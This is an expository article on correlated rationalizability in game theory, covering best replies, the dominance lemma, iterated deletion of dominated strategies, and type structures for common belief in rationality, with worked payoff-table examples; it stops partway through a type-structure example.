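# Correlated rationalizability and its foundation in common belief in rationality

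## What rational players can be expected to do

Correlated rationalizability is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. A solution concept is a rule for determining which strategies or outcomes to expect in each game. Under correlated rationalizability, a player can be expected to use any strategy that is a best choice given some belief about what the others will do, as long as that belief includes only strategies that meet the same condition for the others. The word "correlated" means that a player with two or more opponents may believe that their choices go together, for instance that two opponents will either both turn left or both turn right, even though each chooses alone.

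Correlated rationalizability owes much of its standing to a result in epistemic game theory, the branch of game theory that studies what players believe about one another. In a finite game, the correlated rationalizable strategies are exactly those that players can choose when all of them are rational, all believe that all are rational, all believe that all believe it, and so on without end. Zoble (2025) calls this the "Fundamental Theorem of Epistemic Game Theory" in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*. The proof requires a mathematical model of beliefs about beliefs, and a model that leaves out too many beliefs may yield fewer strategies. The set of strategies can also change if "rational" or "believes" is defined differently.

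### Games, beliefs and best replies

In a finite game in strategic form, a finite number of players each choose a strategy without seeing the others' choices. Each player $i$ has a finite set $S_i$ of strategies and a payoff function $u_i$, which assigns a number to every combination of one strategy per player. These numbers measure utility, so they already reflect everything the player cares about. An "opponent" is any other player, including one who has the same interests.

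In the game below, Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and the first number in each cell is Row's payoff. The game comes from Bernheim (1984), in the compact form used in Dekel and Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2015).

| | L (left) | C (centre) | R (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** (top) | 7, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **M** (middle) | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **B** (bottom) | 0, 7 | 0, 5 | 7, 0 |

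Row does not know what Column will do, so Row needs a belief. Write $S_{-i}$ for the set of strategy profiles of everyone except player $i$. A belief about play is a probability distribution $\mu$ over $S_{-i}$, and the expected payoff of a strategy $s_i$ under that belief is

$$u_i(s_i,\mu)=\sum_{s_{-i}\in S_{-i}}\mu(s_{-i})\,u_i(s_i,s_{-i}).$$

The strategy $s_i$ is a best reply to $\mu$ if no other strategy of player $i$ has a higher expected payoff under $\mu$. If Row thinks L and C are equally likely, T and M each have an expected payoff of 3.5 and B has 0, so T and M are both best replies. If Row thinks L and R are equally likely, M is the only best reply, because it yields 5 while T and B each yield 3.5. If Row rules out C, T is a best reply only if Row gives L a probability of at least 5/7.

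A player is rational here if she chooses a best reply to her own belief, whether or not that belief is sensible.

Some strategies are bad under every belief. To say which, we need mixed strategies. A pure strategy is a single element of $S_i$, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such elements. A strategy $s_i$ is strictly dominated if there is a pure or mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ with

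$$u_i(\sigma_i,s_{-i})>u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\quad\text{for every } s_{-i}\in S_{-i}.$$

The table contains no strictly dominated strategy, since every row and every column is the best reply to something. But suppose Row also has a fourth strategy, X, which gives her a payoff of 5.5 against L, 0.5 against C and 2 against R. None of the original rows beats X against every column, because T does worse against C, M does worse against L, and B does worse against both. But a fair coin toss between T and M has expected payoffs of 6, 1 and 2.5, so it strictly dominates X. A rational Row therefore never plays X. Whatever she believes, the coin toss has a higher expected payoff than X, and since that payoff is the average of T's and M's, at least one of T and M must beat X as well. It is also true, though much less obvious, that in finite games every strategy that is never a best reply is strictly dominated.

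The argument about X uses the mixed strategy only for comparison and doesn't require anyone to randomise. Epistemic game theory rarely assumes that players do. Most of this literature adopts the interpretation described by Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, in which each player chooses a definite action and the mixture represents the uncertainty of other players, who may not know which action it is. Dekel and Siniscalchi likewise treat mixed strategies as actual choices only when the game includes an explicit randomising device. Leaving out mixed strategies as choices loses little, because a mixture never has a higher expected payoff than the best of its pure strategies. Bernheim (1984) also proved in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* that, in finite games, every pure strategy with positive weight in a rationalizable mixed strategy is itself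 rationalizable.

With two players, Row's belief about Column has the same mathematical form as a mixed strategy for Column. With three players, a player's belief about the other two is a distribution over pairs of their choices, which can be correlated in ways that two independent mixed strategies cannot produce.

### Rationality without correct beliefs

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked "what can be inferred about the outcome of a noncooperative game" from the players' rationality and the information they have. (A game is noncooperative if players cannot make binding agreements.) More precisely, what can an observer predict by assuming only that the players are rational and that they all understand this about one another?

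For decades the usual prediction was a Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. The game in the table has exactly one Nash equilibrium, (M, C), even counting mixed strategies.

Nash equilibrium requires more than rationality. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe its textbook interpretation as "rationality plus correct beliefs". Aumann and Brandenburger observe that if each player is rational, knows her own payoff function and knows what the others are choosing, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is optimising against correct beliefs. No player has to think that the others are rational, but each must know their choices, and it is hard to see how she could in a game where everyone chooses without seeing what the others have done.

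Bernheim and Pearce made this objection independently, in papers that *Econometrica* printed back to back in July 1984. Bernheim argued that a player who does not know the others' strategies cannot optimise against them and can only make a choice that some internally consistent system of beliefs would justify. He then considered whether something outside the game could bring the players' beliefs into line. Repetition does not help, he argued, because players who know they will meet again are playing a larger game, which they also play only once, while players who do not know it have nothing to connect one round with the next. Talking beforehand helps more. If the players agree on a Nash equilibrium, nobody who expects the others to keep the agreement has a reason to break it. Even so, a player could, without being irrational, expect her opponent to deviate because she thinks he expects her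 to deviate, though Bernheim granted that this would be an odd thing to believe after such an agreement.

A Nash equilibrium may also stand out as the obvious choice. Bernheim borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York but have not arranged a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building, so two natives will meet, as will two tourists. But a native who has to meet a tourist, each knowing the other's habit, has no obvious place to go. A similar problem can arise when a game has several equilibria. In a game with three players and two equilibria, one player may think that her first opponent expects one equilibrium and her second opponent expects the other, and her best reply may then belong to neither equilibrium. Bernheim concluded that Nash equilibrium rests on a psychological hypothesis about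 expectations that is plausible in some games but not in others.

Dekel and Siniscalchi are more hopeful about learning, which they think may provide the more compelling case for Nash equilibrium. But they agree with Bernheim that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium behaviour.

In the game in the table, Row can defend T if she expects Column to play L. Column would play L if he expected B, Row would play B if she expected R, and Column would play R if he expected T. Row can repeat this cycle of reasons indefinitely without attributing to either player a choice that is not a best reply, so T, B, L and R are all defensible. M and C are too, since each is the best reply to the other. Rationality and common belief in it therefore exclude no strategy in this game, even though the Nash equilibrium is only one of the nine cells.

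Bernheim's original version of the game gives each player a fourth strategy, and there the reasoning rules out both of these. No belief justifies Column's fourth strategy, and Row's is worth playing only if Column might play his. If Row believes Column is rational, she therefore won't play hers, although it would be a good choice against a less rational opponent. Bernheim also pointed out that the players might be happy to avoid the equilibrium. If both keep to the four corners of the table and are equally likely to outguess each other, each expects 3.5, compared with 2 at the equilibrium (M, C), or 3 in his version. He offered this as suggestive only, and he admitted that the point forecasts in the circle, where everyone is certain of a single strategy, are unrealistic and were meant to keep the example simple.

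Rational players may still play a Nash equilibrium, but predicting that they will requires an assumption beyond rationality. Without that assumption, the theory predicts less. Bernheim regarded the multiplicity of rationalizable strategies as a severe problem for a predictive theory, and in the game above rationalizability rules out no strategies at all. Pearce stressed that rationalizability can also be stricter than Nash equilibrium, because in games with an explicit order of moves, the players' information often rules out certain "unreasonable" Nash equilibria.

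Pearce's version rests on three assumptions, which Zoble quotes. First, a player who has no objective probabilities for another player's choice forms subjective ones that are consistent with everything she knows. Second, she maximises her expected utility given those probabilities. Third, the structure of the game, including all strategies and payoffs, is common knowledge, and so is the fact that every player meets the first two requirements. Bernheim's premises are much the same. Players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and it is common knowledge that everyone obeys the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty.

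The assumption of common knowledge separates this from ordinary decision theory. Without it, we could conclude only that Row will not play X in the game with the extra row. Common knowledge lets Column rely on that conclusion and lets Row rely on Column's doing so, which may eliminate more strategies, round by round.

The original definitions of rationalizability also required a player to treat her opponents' choices as statistically independent. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) distinguished this concept, independent rationalizability, from correlated rationalizability, which drops the requirement. The two coincide in two-player games.

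### Knowledge and belief

An event is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Later authors mostly replaced "knowledge" with "belief" in this definition, which is a substantive change.

Dekel and Gul set out the standard model of knowledge in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*. In each possible state of the world, a player's information leaves a set of states open, which always includes the true one. She knows an event if it holds in every state in this set, so whatever she knows is true. Belief with probability one, which Dekel and Gul call certainty, can be false. For example, Row can put probability one on L while Column is playing R.

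Belief describes what players think about each other's reasoning better than knowledge does. Row may be quite sure that Column is rational, but nothing in the game lets her check, and she would behave the same way if she were wrong. Dekel and Siniscalchi also have a methodological reason for using belief, which is that they want to start from attitudes an observer could in principle elicit by offering bets. Row will accept the same bets on L whether or not Column is going to play it.

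Common knowledge of rationality implies that the players are rational, but common belief in rationality does not, because beliefs can be false. Column may be certain that Row is rational, and Row may be certain that Column is certain of it, yet Row may still be irrational and play X. Common belief in rationality therefore restricts only what players believe. To restrict what they do, a theory must also assume that they are rational. The literature calls the two assumptions together "rationality and common belief in rationality", or RCBR. Older papers vary in their vocabulary; Aumann and Brandenburger, for instance, write that a player "knows" an event when she assigns it probability one.

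A player can also be right that everyone is rational but wrong about what they will do. Suppose Row plays T because she is certain that Column will play L, while Column plays R because he is certain that Row will play T. Both are rational, and each may correctly believe that the other is. Yet Row is wrong about Column's choice and gets 0 instead of the 7 she expected. Nash equilibrium excludes such mistakes by definition, but rationality and common belief in rationality give no grounds for excluding them.

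## Three equivalent definitions of correlated rationalizability

The most direct way to define correlated rationalizability is to delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the opponents' strategies, then every strategy that is a best response only to beliefs that give deleted strategies positive probability, and so on until no more strategies can be deleted.

The game below comes from Friedenberg and Keisler's *Iterated Dominance Revisited* (2020). Ann picks a row, Bob picks a column, and Ann's payoff is first in each cell.

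| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Bob gets 0 from R whatever Ann does, and at least 1 from L or C, so R is not a best reply to any belief. For Ann, U is a best reply to L, M to C, and D to R, so the first round deletes only R. D is a best reply only if Ann gives R a probability of at least 19/61. Once she rules R out, D gives her 0 while U and M give her at least 1, so the second round deletes D. The third round deletes nothing, because U and L are best replies to each other and so are M and C. The correlated rationalizable strategies are U and M for Ann and L and C for Bob.

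To write this down for any finite game, let $E=E_1\times\dots\times E_n$ be a product set of strategies, with $E_i\subseteq S_i$ for each player, and let $\Delta(E_{-i})$ be the set of beliefs that give probability one to $E_{-i}$. With two or more opponents, these beliefs may be correlated. Define

$$\rho_i(E)=\{s_i\in S_i : s_i \text{ is a best reply to some } \mu\in\Delta(E_{-i})\},\qquad \rho(E)=\rho_1(E)\times\dots\times\rho_n(E).$$

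So $\rho(E)$ contains whatever rational players might choose if each is certain that the others will stay within $E$. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, a textbook, call $\rho$ the justification operator. Correlated rationalizability results from applying it again and again, starting with all strategies:

$$S^0=S,\qquad S^{k+1}=\rho(S^k),\qquad S^\infty=\bigcap_{k\ge 0}S^k.$$

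The operator is monotone, meaning that if $E\subseteq F$ then $\rho(E)\subseteq\rho(F)$, because $F$ permits every belief that $E$ permits and so justifies every strategy that $E$ justifies. A deleted strategy therefore never returns in a later round. The first round can only remove strategies, so the second round permits no new beliefs and cannot restore a strategy that the first deleted. The same argument applies to each later round.

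In a finite game, each player has at least one strategy that survives. A player with finitely many strategies has a best reply to every belief, so no round can delete all of a player's strategies. The procedure must also stop, because each round that changes anything deletes at least one strategy. Since each player keeps at least one, at most $\sum_i(|S_i|-1)$ rounds can make a deletion. For a 3 by 3 game the limit is four. Ann and Bob's game takes two rounds, but Battigalli and colleagues have another 3 by 3 game that takes all four, deleting one strategy per round and leaving each player with a single strategy.

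### Best-reply sets

The deletion procedure starts with everything and removes what it cannot justify. One can also start with a small set of strategies and ask whether it justifies itself. A product set $B$ is a best-reply set if, for every player $i$ and every $s_i\in B_i$, there is a belief $\mu\in\Delta(B_{-i})$ to which $s_i$ is a best reply. In terms of the operator, the condition is

$$B\subseteq\rho(B).$$

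In Brandenburger and Dekel's basic definition, a strategy is correlated rationalizable if it belongs to some best-reply set. Each player's set of correlated rationalizable strategies is therefore the union of that player's strategies across all best-reply sets.

Ann and Bob's game has three non-empty best-reply sets, $\{U\}\times\{L\}$, $\{M\}\times\{C\}$ and $\{U,M\}\times\{L,C\}$. Taking the union of the two small sets player by player gives the large set, which also contains the profile (U, C), found in neither small set. Ann and Bob play (U, C) if Ann is certain that Bob will play L and Bob is certain that Ann will play M.

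The player-by-player union of best-reply sets is always a best-reply set itself. If a strategy is a best reply to a belief that gives probability one to a small set, the same belief gives probability one to any larger set and still justifies the strategy. There is therefore a largest best-reply set, and it is the same as $S^\infty$. To see this, suppose that $B$ is a best-reply set. Since $B\subseteq S$, monotonicity gives

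$$B\subseteq\rho(B)\subseteq\rho(S)=S^1,$$

and applying $\rho$ again gives $B\subseteq\rho(B)\subseteq\rho(S^1)=S^2$, and likewise for every later round. So the procedure never deletes a member of a best-reply set. In the other direction, when the procedure stops in a finite game, it has reached a set with $S^\infty=\rho(S^\infty)$, which is itself a best-reply set. (In some games with infinitely many strategies this last equality fails.)

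A best-reply set replaces an endless chain of conjectures. Bernheim's original definition spelled out this chain by assigning a set of strategies to every finite sequence of players, to represent what one player thinks a second thinks a third might do. Every strategy in these sets had to be a best reply to some belief about the next link in the chain. He proved that this definition gives the same strategies as repeated deletion and as the largest set with $B=\rho(B)$, though his version of $\rho$ required beliefs to be independent. The circle of reasons in his game means that $\{T,B\}\times\{L,R\}$ is a best-reply set.

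To show that a strategy is rationalizable, it is enough to find one best-reply set that contains it, and that set may be small. Showing that a strategy is not rationalizable this way would require checking every candidate set, so it is easier to run the deletion.

### The dominance lemma

We can delete a strategy only if no belief justifies it. Since there are infinitely many beliefs, we check instead whether some mixed strategy strictly dominates it. A strictly dominated strategy, like X in the earlier game, is never a best reply. Conversely, in a finite game, a strategy that is not a best reply to any belief is strictly dominated, a result Battigalli and colleagues credit to Abraham Wald and to Pearce.

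An example shows why one might expect this. Suppose R has already been eliminated and Ann has an extra strategy, Z, which pays her a fixed amount $z$ whether Bob plays L or C. If she gives L probability $p$, U is worth $3p+1$ to her and M is worth $5-4p$. The two are equal at $p=4/7$, where each is worth 19/7, or about 2.71. At any other $p$, one of them is worth more than that. So Z is a best reply to some belief exactly when $z$ is at least 19/7.

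If Ann plays U with probability 4/7 and M with probability 3/7, her expected payoff is 19/7 against both L and C. This mixture strictly dominates Z whenever $z$ is below 19/7. These are exactly the values of $z$ for which no belief justifies Z, so whenever Z is undominated, it is a best reply to some belief.

To prove that the same is true in general, fix a strategy $s_i^*$ that is not a best reply to any belief and set up an auxiliary two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Player $i$ chooses a mixed strategy $\sigma_i$. An imaginary adversary chooses a belief $\mu\in\Delta(S_{-i})$ and pays player $i$ the amount by which $\sigma_i$ outdoes $s_i^*$:

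$$g(\sigma_i,\mu)=u_i(\sigma_i,\mu)-u_i(s_i^*,\mu).$$

Whatever belief the adversary chooses, player $i$ has something better than $s_i^*$, so $\max_{\sigma_i}g(\sigma_i,\mu)$ is positive for every $\mu$. This maximum varies continuously with $\mu$, and the set of beliefs is closed and bounded, so there is a belief at which the maximum is smallest. Call that smallest value $v$. It is still positive. John von Neumann's minimax theorem now allows us to reverse the order of the choices:

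$$\max_{\sigma_i}\min_{\mu}g(\sigma_i,\mu)=\min_{\mu}\max_{\sigma_i}g(\sigma_i,\mu)=v>0.$$

There is thus a single mixed strategy $\sigma_i^*$ that beats $s_i^*$ by at least $v$ under every belief. That includes the beliefs that are certain of one profile, so

$$u_i(\sigma_i^*,s_{-i})\ge u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})+v\quad\text{for every } s_{-i}\in S_{-i},$$

and $\sigma_i^*$ strictly dominates $s_i^*$. The minimax theorem does the real work here. Without it, we would know only that each belief has some strategy that beats $s_i^*$, possibly a different one for each belief.

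Battigalli and colleagues describe the same result geometrically. They represent each strategy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs against each profile of the others' strategies. The mixed strategies form a convex region. If $s_i^*$ is undominated, no point of the region lies above it in every coordinate, so some hyperplane through $s_i^*$ has the whole region on one side. Its coefficients are non-negative and, when rescaled to sum to one, form a belief to which $s_i^*$ is a best reply. In the example, U is the point (4, 1), M is the point (1, 5), and the line through them is $4x+3y=19$. The coefficients 4 and 3 rescale to 4/7 and 3/7, the belief at which Ann is indifferent between U and M.

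One step of the proof requires correlated beliefs. The minimax theorem requires the adversary's options to form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two available beliefs is also available. The set of all distributions over $S_{-i}$ is convex, but Hillas and Kohlberg (*Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, 1996) point out that the set of independent distributions is not. For example, suppose two opponents each go left or right. Certainty that both go left is an independent belief, and so is certainty that both go right. Their even average gives each of these two cases probability one half. This average is not independent, because each opponent goes left half the time, and independence would then give all four combinations probability one quarter.

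Averaging the beliefs about each opponent separately keeps them independent, but Hillas and Kohlberg note that the argument then fails at a different step, because the expected payoff is no longer linear in the belief. This problem does not arise with a single opponent. With two or more, a strictly dominated strategy is still never a best reply to an independent belief, but an undominated strategy may be a best reply only to correlated beliefs.

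### Repeated deletion of dominated strategies

The lemma suggests a definition that does not mention beliefs at all. Start with $N^0=S$ and in each round keep the strategies that nothing still in the game strictly dominates:

$$N_i^{k+1}=\{s_i\in N_i^k:\ \text{no }\sigma_i\in\Delta(N_i^k)\text{ has }u_i(\sigma_i,s_{-i})>u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\text{ for all }s_{-i}\in N_{-i}^k\}.$$

The strategies that survive every round are the iteratively undominated strategies. In Ann and Bob's game, L strictly dominates R, and once R is eliminated, U strictly dominates D, so each round eliminates the same strategies as before. Battigalli and colleagues prove that $N^k=S^k$ at every round of every finite game.

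For the first round, this is the lemma. Later rounds need one more argument, because the two procedures compare a strategy with different alternatives. Under $\rho$, the strategy must be a best reply among all strategies in $S_i$, including those already deleted, while the dominance procedure compares it only with the survivors. But no deleted strategy can do better than every survivor against a belief that is still permitted. That belief was also permitted in every earlier round, so its best replies have survived. The best of the survivors against that belief is therefore also best in $S_i$, and we can apply the lemma to the smaller game.

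In *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Apt traces the two kinds of comparison to the original papers. Bernheim's procedure keeps strategies that are best replies in the original game, while Pearce's keeps those that are best replies in the game that remains after each round of elimination. The two procedures give the same result if every belief has a best reply. In some infinite games, some beliefs have none, and the results can differ.

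The agreement also depends on starting with the full game, because deletion by dominance is not monotone. In the full game, R is the first strategy deleted. If we start with a restricted game in which Bob has only R, nothing dominates R, so it stays. The operator $\rho$ would still exclude R, because it compares R with L and C whether or not they are in the starting set.

In finite games, the order of deletion does not affect the final set, provided that deletion continues until no strategy is dominated. Someone working through a game by hand can therefore delete some dominated strategies and leave others for later, or delete all of one player's dominated strategies before turning to the next player.

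To see why, let $F$ be the set left at the end of any such sequence, and let $b$ be a best reply in $S_i$ to a belief $\mu\in\Delta(F_{-i})$. Every profile with positive probability under $\mu$ survives each stage, so a mixture that strictly dominated $b$ at any stage would have a higher expected payoff under $\mu$, which is impossible. So $b$ is in $F_i$. Now take any strategy $s_i$ in $F_i$. Nothing in $F$ dominates it, so by the lemma it is a best reply among the strategies in $F_i$ to some belief on $F_{-i}$. Since $F_i$ also contains a best reply to that belief from all of $S_i$, $s_i$ must do equally well, and is therefore a best reply in the full game. Hence $F$ is a best-reply set, and $F\subseteq S^\infty$. Conversely, each strategy in $S^\infty$ is a best reply to a belief about the opponents' strategies in $S^\infty$, so none of them can be the first to be eliminated, and all of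 them are in $F$.

Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, credits Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990) with the order-independence result for dominance by pure strategies and Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) with the result for dominance by mixed strategies. These proofs show that the order of deletion does not affect the outcome for strict dominance in finite games, contrary to a footnote in which Bernheim wrote that it does with more than two players. Order does matter for weak dominance, where the dominating strategy need only be at least as good against every combination of the opponents' strategies and better against at least one.

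### Checking a strategy with a linear programme

Each check in the procedure is a linear programme, the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. To find out whether $s_i^*$ is strictly dominated, choose the probabilities $\sigma_i(t)$ of a mixed strategy and a number $\varepsilon$ so as to

$$\text{maximise }\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t\in S_i}\sigma_i(t)\,u_i(t,s_{-i})\ \ge\ u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }s_{-i}\in S_{-i},$$

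where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. The maximum is never negative, since $\sigma_i$ could simply be $s_i^*$ itself, with $\varepsilon=0$. If it is positive, $s_i^*$ is strictly dominated and the solution is a mixture that dominates it. In later rounds, the same programme runs on the strategies that are left. For D in the game without R, the maximum is 19/7, which the mixture of U and M from the earlier example attains.

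We can also search for a belief directly. The strategy $s_i^*$ is a best reply to $\mu$ if

$$\sum_{s_{-i}\in S_{-i}}\mu(s_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})-u_i(t,s_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every }t\in S_i,$$

and these inequalities are linear in the unknown probabilities $\mu(s_{-i})$. Battigalli and colleagues start from this system when they prove the dominance lemma. They use Farkas' lemma, a theorem of linear algebra by which exactly one of two related systems of inequalities has a solution. Here, a solution to one is a belief that justifies $s_i^*$, and a solution to the other gives, after rescaling, a mixture that dominates it. Whichever way the check turns out, there is a short proof of the answer that anyone can verify by substituting the numbers.

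Ann and Bob's game requires fifteen checks if we test every remaining strategy in each round: six in the first, five in the second, and four in the third to confirm that no more can be eliminated. With more than two players, the independent version is harder to compute this way because the probability of a profile is a product of unknown probabilities, one for each opponent, so the inequalities are no longer linear.

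### Who introduced the correlated version

Bernheim and Pearce required independent beliefs, but both were aware of the alternative. Bernheim considered allowing correlated beliefs and decided that this would be "nonsensical" in a purely non-cooperative setting, because the players' choices cannot affect one another. He added in a footnote that if the players can communicate, the communication should be part of the game, but he conceded that one could easily relax the assumption to allow for informal communication beforehand. He also knew how independence affected the link with dominance. He wrote that his procedure is equivalent to deleting strictly dominated strategies when there are two players, but leaves a smaller set when there are more.

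Brandenburger and Dekel named correlated rationalizability. They allowed only pure strategies and stated that two other definitions, one by chains of justifiable actions and one by repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, are equivalent to the definition by best-reply sets. They did not write out the proofs, which they said were easy to adapt from Bernheim and Pearce. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, Pearce had alluded to both the concept and its equivalence with iterated dominance, but Brandenburger and Dekel were the first to introduce the concept explicitly.

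Later authors use different terms. Hillas and Kohlberg keep "rationalizable" for the independent version, while Battigalli and colleagues use it for the correlated one, which they consider the cleaner and more basic concept. Friedenberg and Keisler avoid the word and speak of iteratively undominated strategies.

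## Type structures and the event that players are rational

Ann gives up D in the second round of deletion because she believes that Bob is rational and so won't play R. In a longer game, she might also need to believe that Bob believes that she is rational, and so on. To prove results about this reasoning, we need a mathematical object that records what Ann believes about Bob's choice, about his beliefs, about his beliefs about her beliefs, and so on without end. We can then define exactly when both players are rational and commonly believe that they are.

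### Belief hierarchies

With two players, Ann's first-order belief is her belief about play, a probability distribution over Bob's strategies. Her second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each consisting of a strategy for Bob and a first-order belief that he might hold. Her third-order belief also covers his second-order beliefs. In symbols, let

$$Z_a^1=S_b,\qquad Z_a^{m+1}=Z_a^m\times\Delta(Z_b^m),$$

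and define $Z_b^m$ in the same way with the players exchanged. Ann's $m$th-order belief is an element of $\Delta(Z_a^m)$, and her belief hierarchy is the infinite sequence $(p^1,p^2,\dots)$ of these beliefs.

The second-order belief has to cover Bob's strategy again, even though the first-order belief already does. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain why with a coordination game in which each player chooses H or T and wants to match the other. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play H or T. She also thinks he is equally likely to be certain that she will play H or certain that she will play T. These beliefs don't determine whether she believes that he is rational, because her joint belief about his strategy and his belief could be any of those in this table, where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1.

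| | Bob is certain of H | Bob is certain of T |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob plays H** | $q/2$ | $(1-q)/2$ |
| **Bob plays T** | $(1-q)/2$ | $q/2$ |

Every row and column adds up to one half. Bob is rational only if he plays what he expects Ann to play, and the probability of that is $q$. If $q=1$, Ann is certain that he is rational, and if $q=0$, she is certain that he isn't. Her separate beliefs about his choice and his expectations are the same in both cases, so we need her joint belief to determine whether she believes he is rational.

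Since each belief in the hierarchy covers everything that the one before it covers, the two have to agree. A hierarchy is coherent if, for every $m\ge 2$,

$$\operatorname{marg}_{Z_a^{m-1}}p^m=p^{m-1},$$

where the marginal on the left is what remains of $p^m$ when we ignore the highest-order part. If Ann's first-order belief is certain of L while her second-order belief gives L only probability one half, her hierarchy is incoherent.

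An observer can in principle use bets to elicit higher-order beliefs too. If Bob bets on Ann's strategy, then Ann's bets on both his strategy and his bets reveal her second-order belief. Dekel and Siniscalchi warn that adding bets changes the game, which may change what the players expect of each other, so the observer has to design the bets carefully.

### How a type stands for a hierarchy

Writing out an infinite hierarchy is impractical. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi introduced a much more compact device, the type structure. It consists of a set $T_i$ of types for each player $i$ and a belief map

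$$\beta_i:T_i\to\Delta(S_{-i}\times T_{-i}),$$

which gives each type a probability distribution over the other players' strategies and types. (If the type sets are infinite, we must also specify which of their subsets count as events, and the belief maps must be measurable.) Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, call a hierarchy an explicit description of a player's beliefs and a type an implicit one. A type has a single probability distribution, like the decision-maker in ordinary Bayesian theory, so we can calculate expectations in the usual way. Its disadvantage is that it has meaning only within a particular type structure.

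Friedenberg and Keisler give two small type structures for Ann and Bob's game from the previous section. In that game, U and L are best replies to each other, as are M and C. D is a best reply to R, which is never a best reply.

In the first structure, Ann has one type, $t_a$, and Bob has one type, $t_b$. Type $t_a$ is certain of the pair $(L,t_b)$, and $t_b$ is certain of $(U,t_a)$. The second structure adds two types of Ann and one of Bob:

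| Type | Belief about the other player's strategy and type |
|---|---|
| $t_a$ | certain of $(L,t_b)$ |
| $u_a$ | certain of $(C,u_b)$ |
| $v_a$ | probability 1/2 each on $(R,t_b)$ and $(R,u_b)$ |
| $t_b$ | certain of $(U,t_a)$ |
| $u_b$ | certain of $(M,u_a)$ |

We can recover the whole belief hierarchy of any type from such a table. For example, ignoring Bob's types gives the first-order belief of $v_a$, which assigns probability one to R. To get her second-order belief, we replace each of Bob's types with its first-order belief. She is certain that Bob plays R, and thinks he is equally likely to be certain of U or certain of M. To get her third-order belief, we replace each of Bob's types with its first two orders of belief. She assigns probability one half to Bob playing R, being certain that Ann plays U, and being certain that Ann is certain of L. She assigns the remaining probability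 to Bob playing R, being certain that Ann plays M, and being certain that Ann is certain of C.

In general, write $\delta_b^k(t_b)$ for the $k$th-order belief of Bob's type $t_b$. The $(m+1)$th-order belief of a type $t_a$ is the distribution of

$$\bigl(s_b,\ \delta_b^1(t_b),\ \dots,\ \delta_b^m(t_b)\bigr)$$

when $(s_b,t_b)$ is drawn from $\beta_a(t_a)$. Dropping the last entry of this list leaves the $m$th-order belief, so the hierarchy of a type is always coherent. Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, a set of lecture slides, shows that each type is also certain that the other player's hierarchy is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

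Two different types can have the same hierarchy. If we gave Ann a fourth type with the same belief as $t_a$, her attitudes to the game would be the same under both types. Dekel and Siniscalchi call such types redundant. They allow only assumptions that could also be stated about hierarchies, because they regard the hierarchies as real and the types as merely a way to represent them. In other models, a type stands for a piece of information, such as the result of a study of an object at auction. In those models it can make sense to distinguish two types with the same beliefs, because they represent different information.

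A type specifies what a player believes but not what she does. A state, which fully describes a situation, therefore lists a strategy and a type for each player. The first structure has nine states. In one of them, $(M,t_a,R,t_b)$, Ann plays M although she is certain that Bob plays L, and Bob plays R, which no belief could justify. The second structure has 54 states, since there are nine pairs of strategies and six pairs of types.

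### The events of rationality and belief

Rationality is a property of a strategy and a type together, because whether a choice is a best reply depends on what the player believes. The rationality event for player $i$ is

$$R_i=\{(s_i,t_i)\in S_i\times T_i:\ s_i \text{ is a best reply to } \operatorname{marg}_{S_{-i}}\beta_i(t_i)\}.$$

For any event $E_{-i}\subseteq S_{-i}\times T_{-i}$ about the other players, the belief operator collects the pairs in which player $i$ believes it:

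$$B_i(E_{-i})=\{(s_i,t_i)\in S_i\times T_i:\ \beta_i(t_i)(E_{-i})=1\}.$$

We can now define rationality and common belief in rationality (RCBR) one level at a time. Let $R_i^1=R_i$ and, for $m\ge 1$,

$$R_i^{m+1}=R_i^m\cap B_i(R_{-i}^m),\qquad \mathrm{RCBR}_i=\bigcap_{m\ge 1}R_i^m,$$

where $R_{-i}^m$ is the product of the other players' sets. The pairs in $R_i^2$ are those in which the player is rational and believes that the others are. In $R_i^3$ she also believes that they are in $R^2$, that is, that they are rational and believe that everyone else is.

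In the first structure, Ann's only type is certain of L, so $R_a^1=\{(U,t_a)\}$. Likewise, $R_b^1=\{(L,t_b)\}$. Type $t_a$ assigns probability 1 to $(L,t_b)$, which is in $R_b^1$, and $t_b$ assigns probability 1 to $(U,t_a)$, which is in $R_a^1$. No strategy-type pair is eliminated at the second level or any later one, so (U, L) is the only pair of strategies consistent with RCBR in this structure. M and C are also correlated rationalizable, but neither type has a belief that would justify them.

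The second structure has more rational pairs:

$$R_a^1=\{(U,t_a),(M,u_a),(D,v_a)\},\qquad R_b^1=\{(L,t_b),(C,u_b)\}.$$

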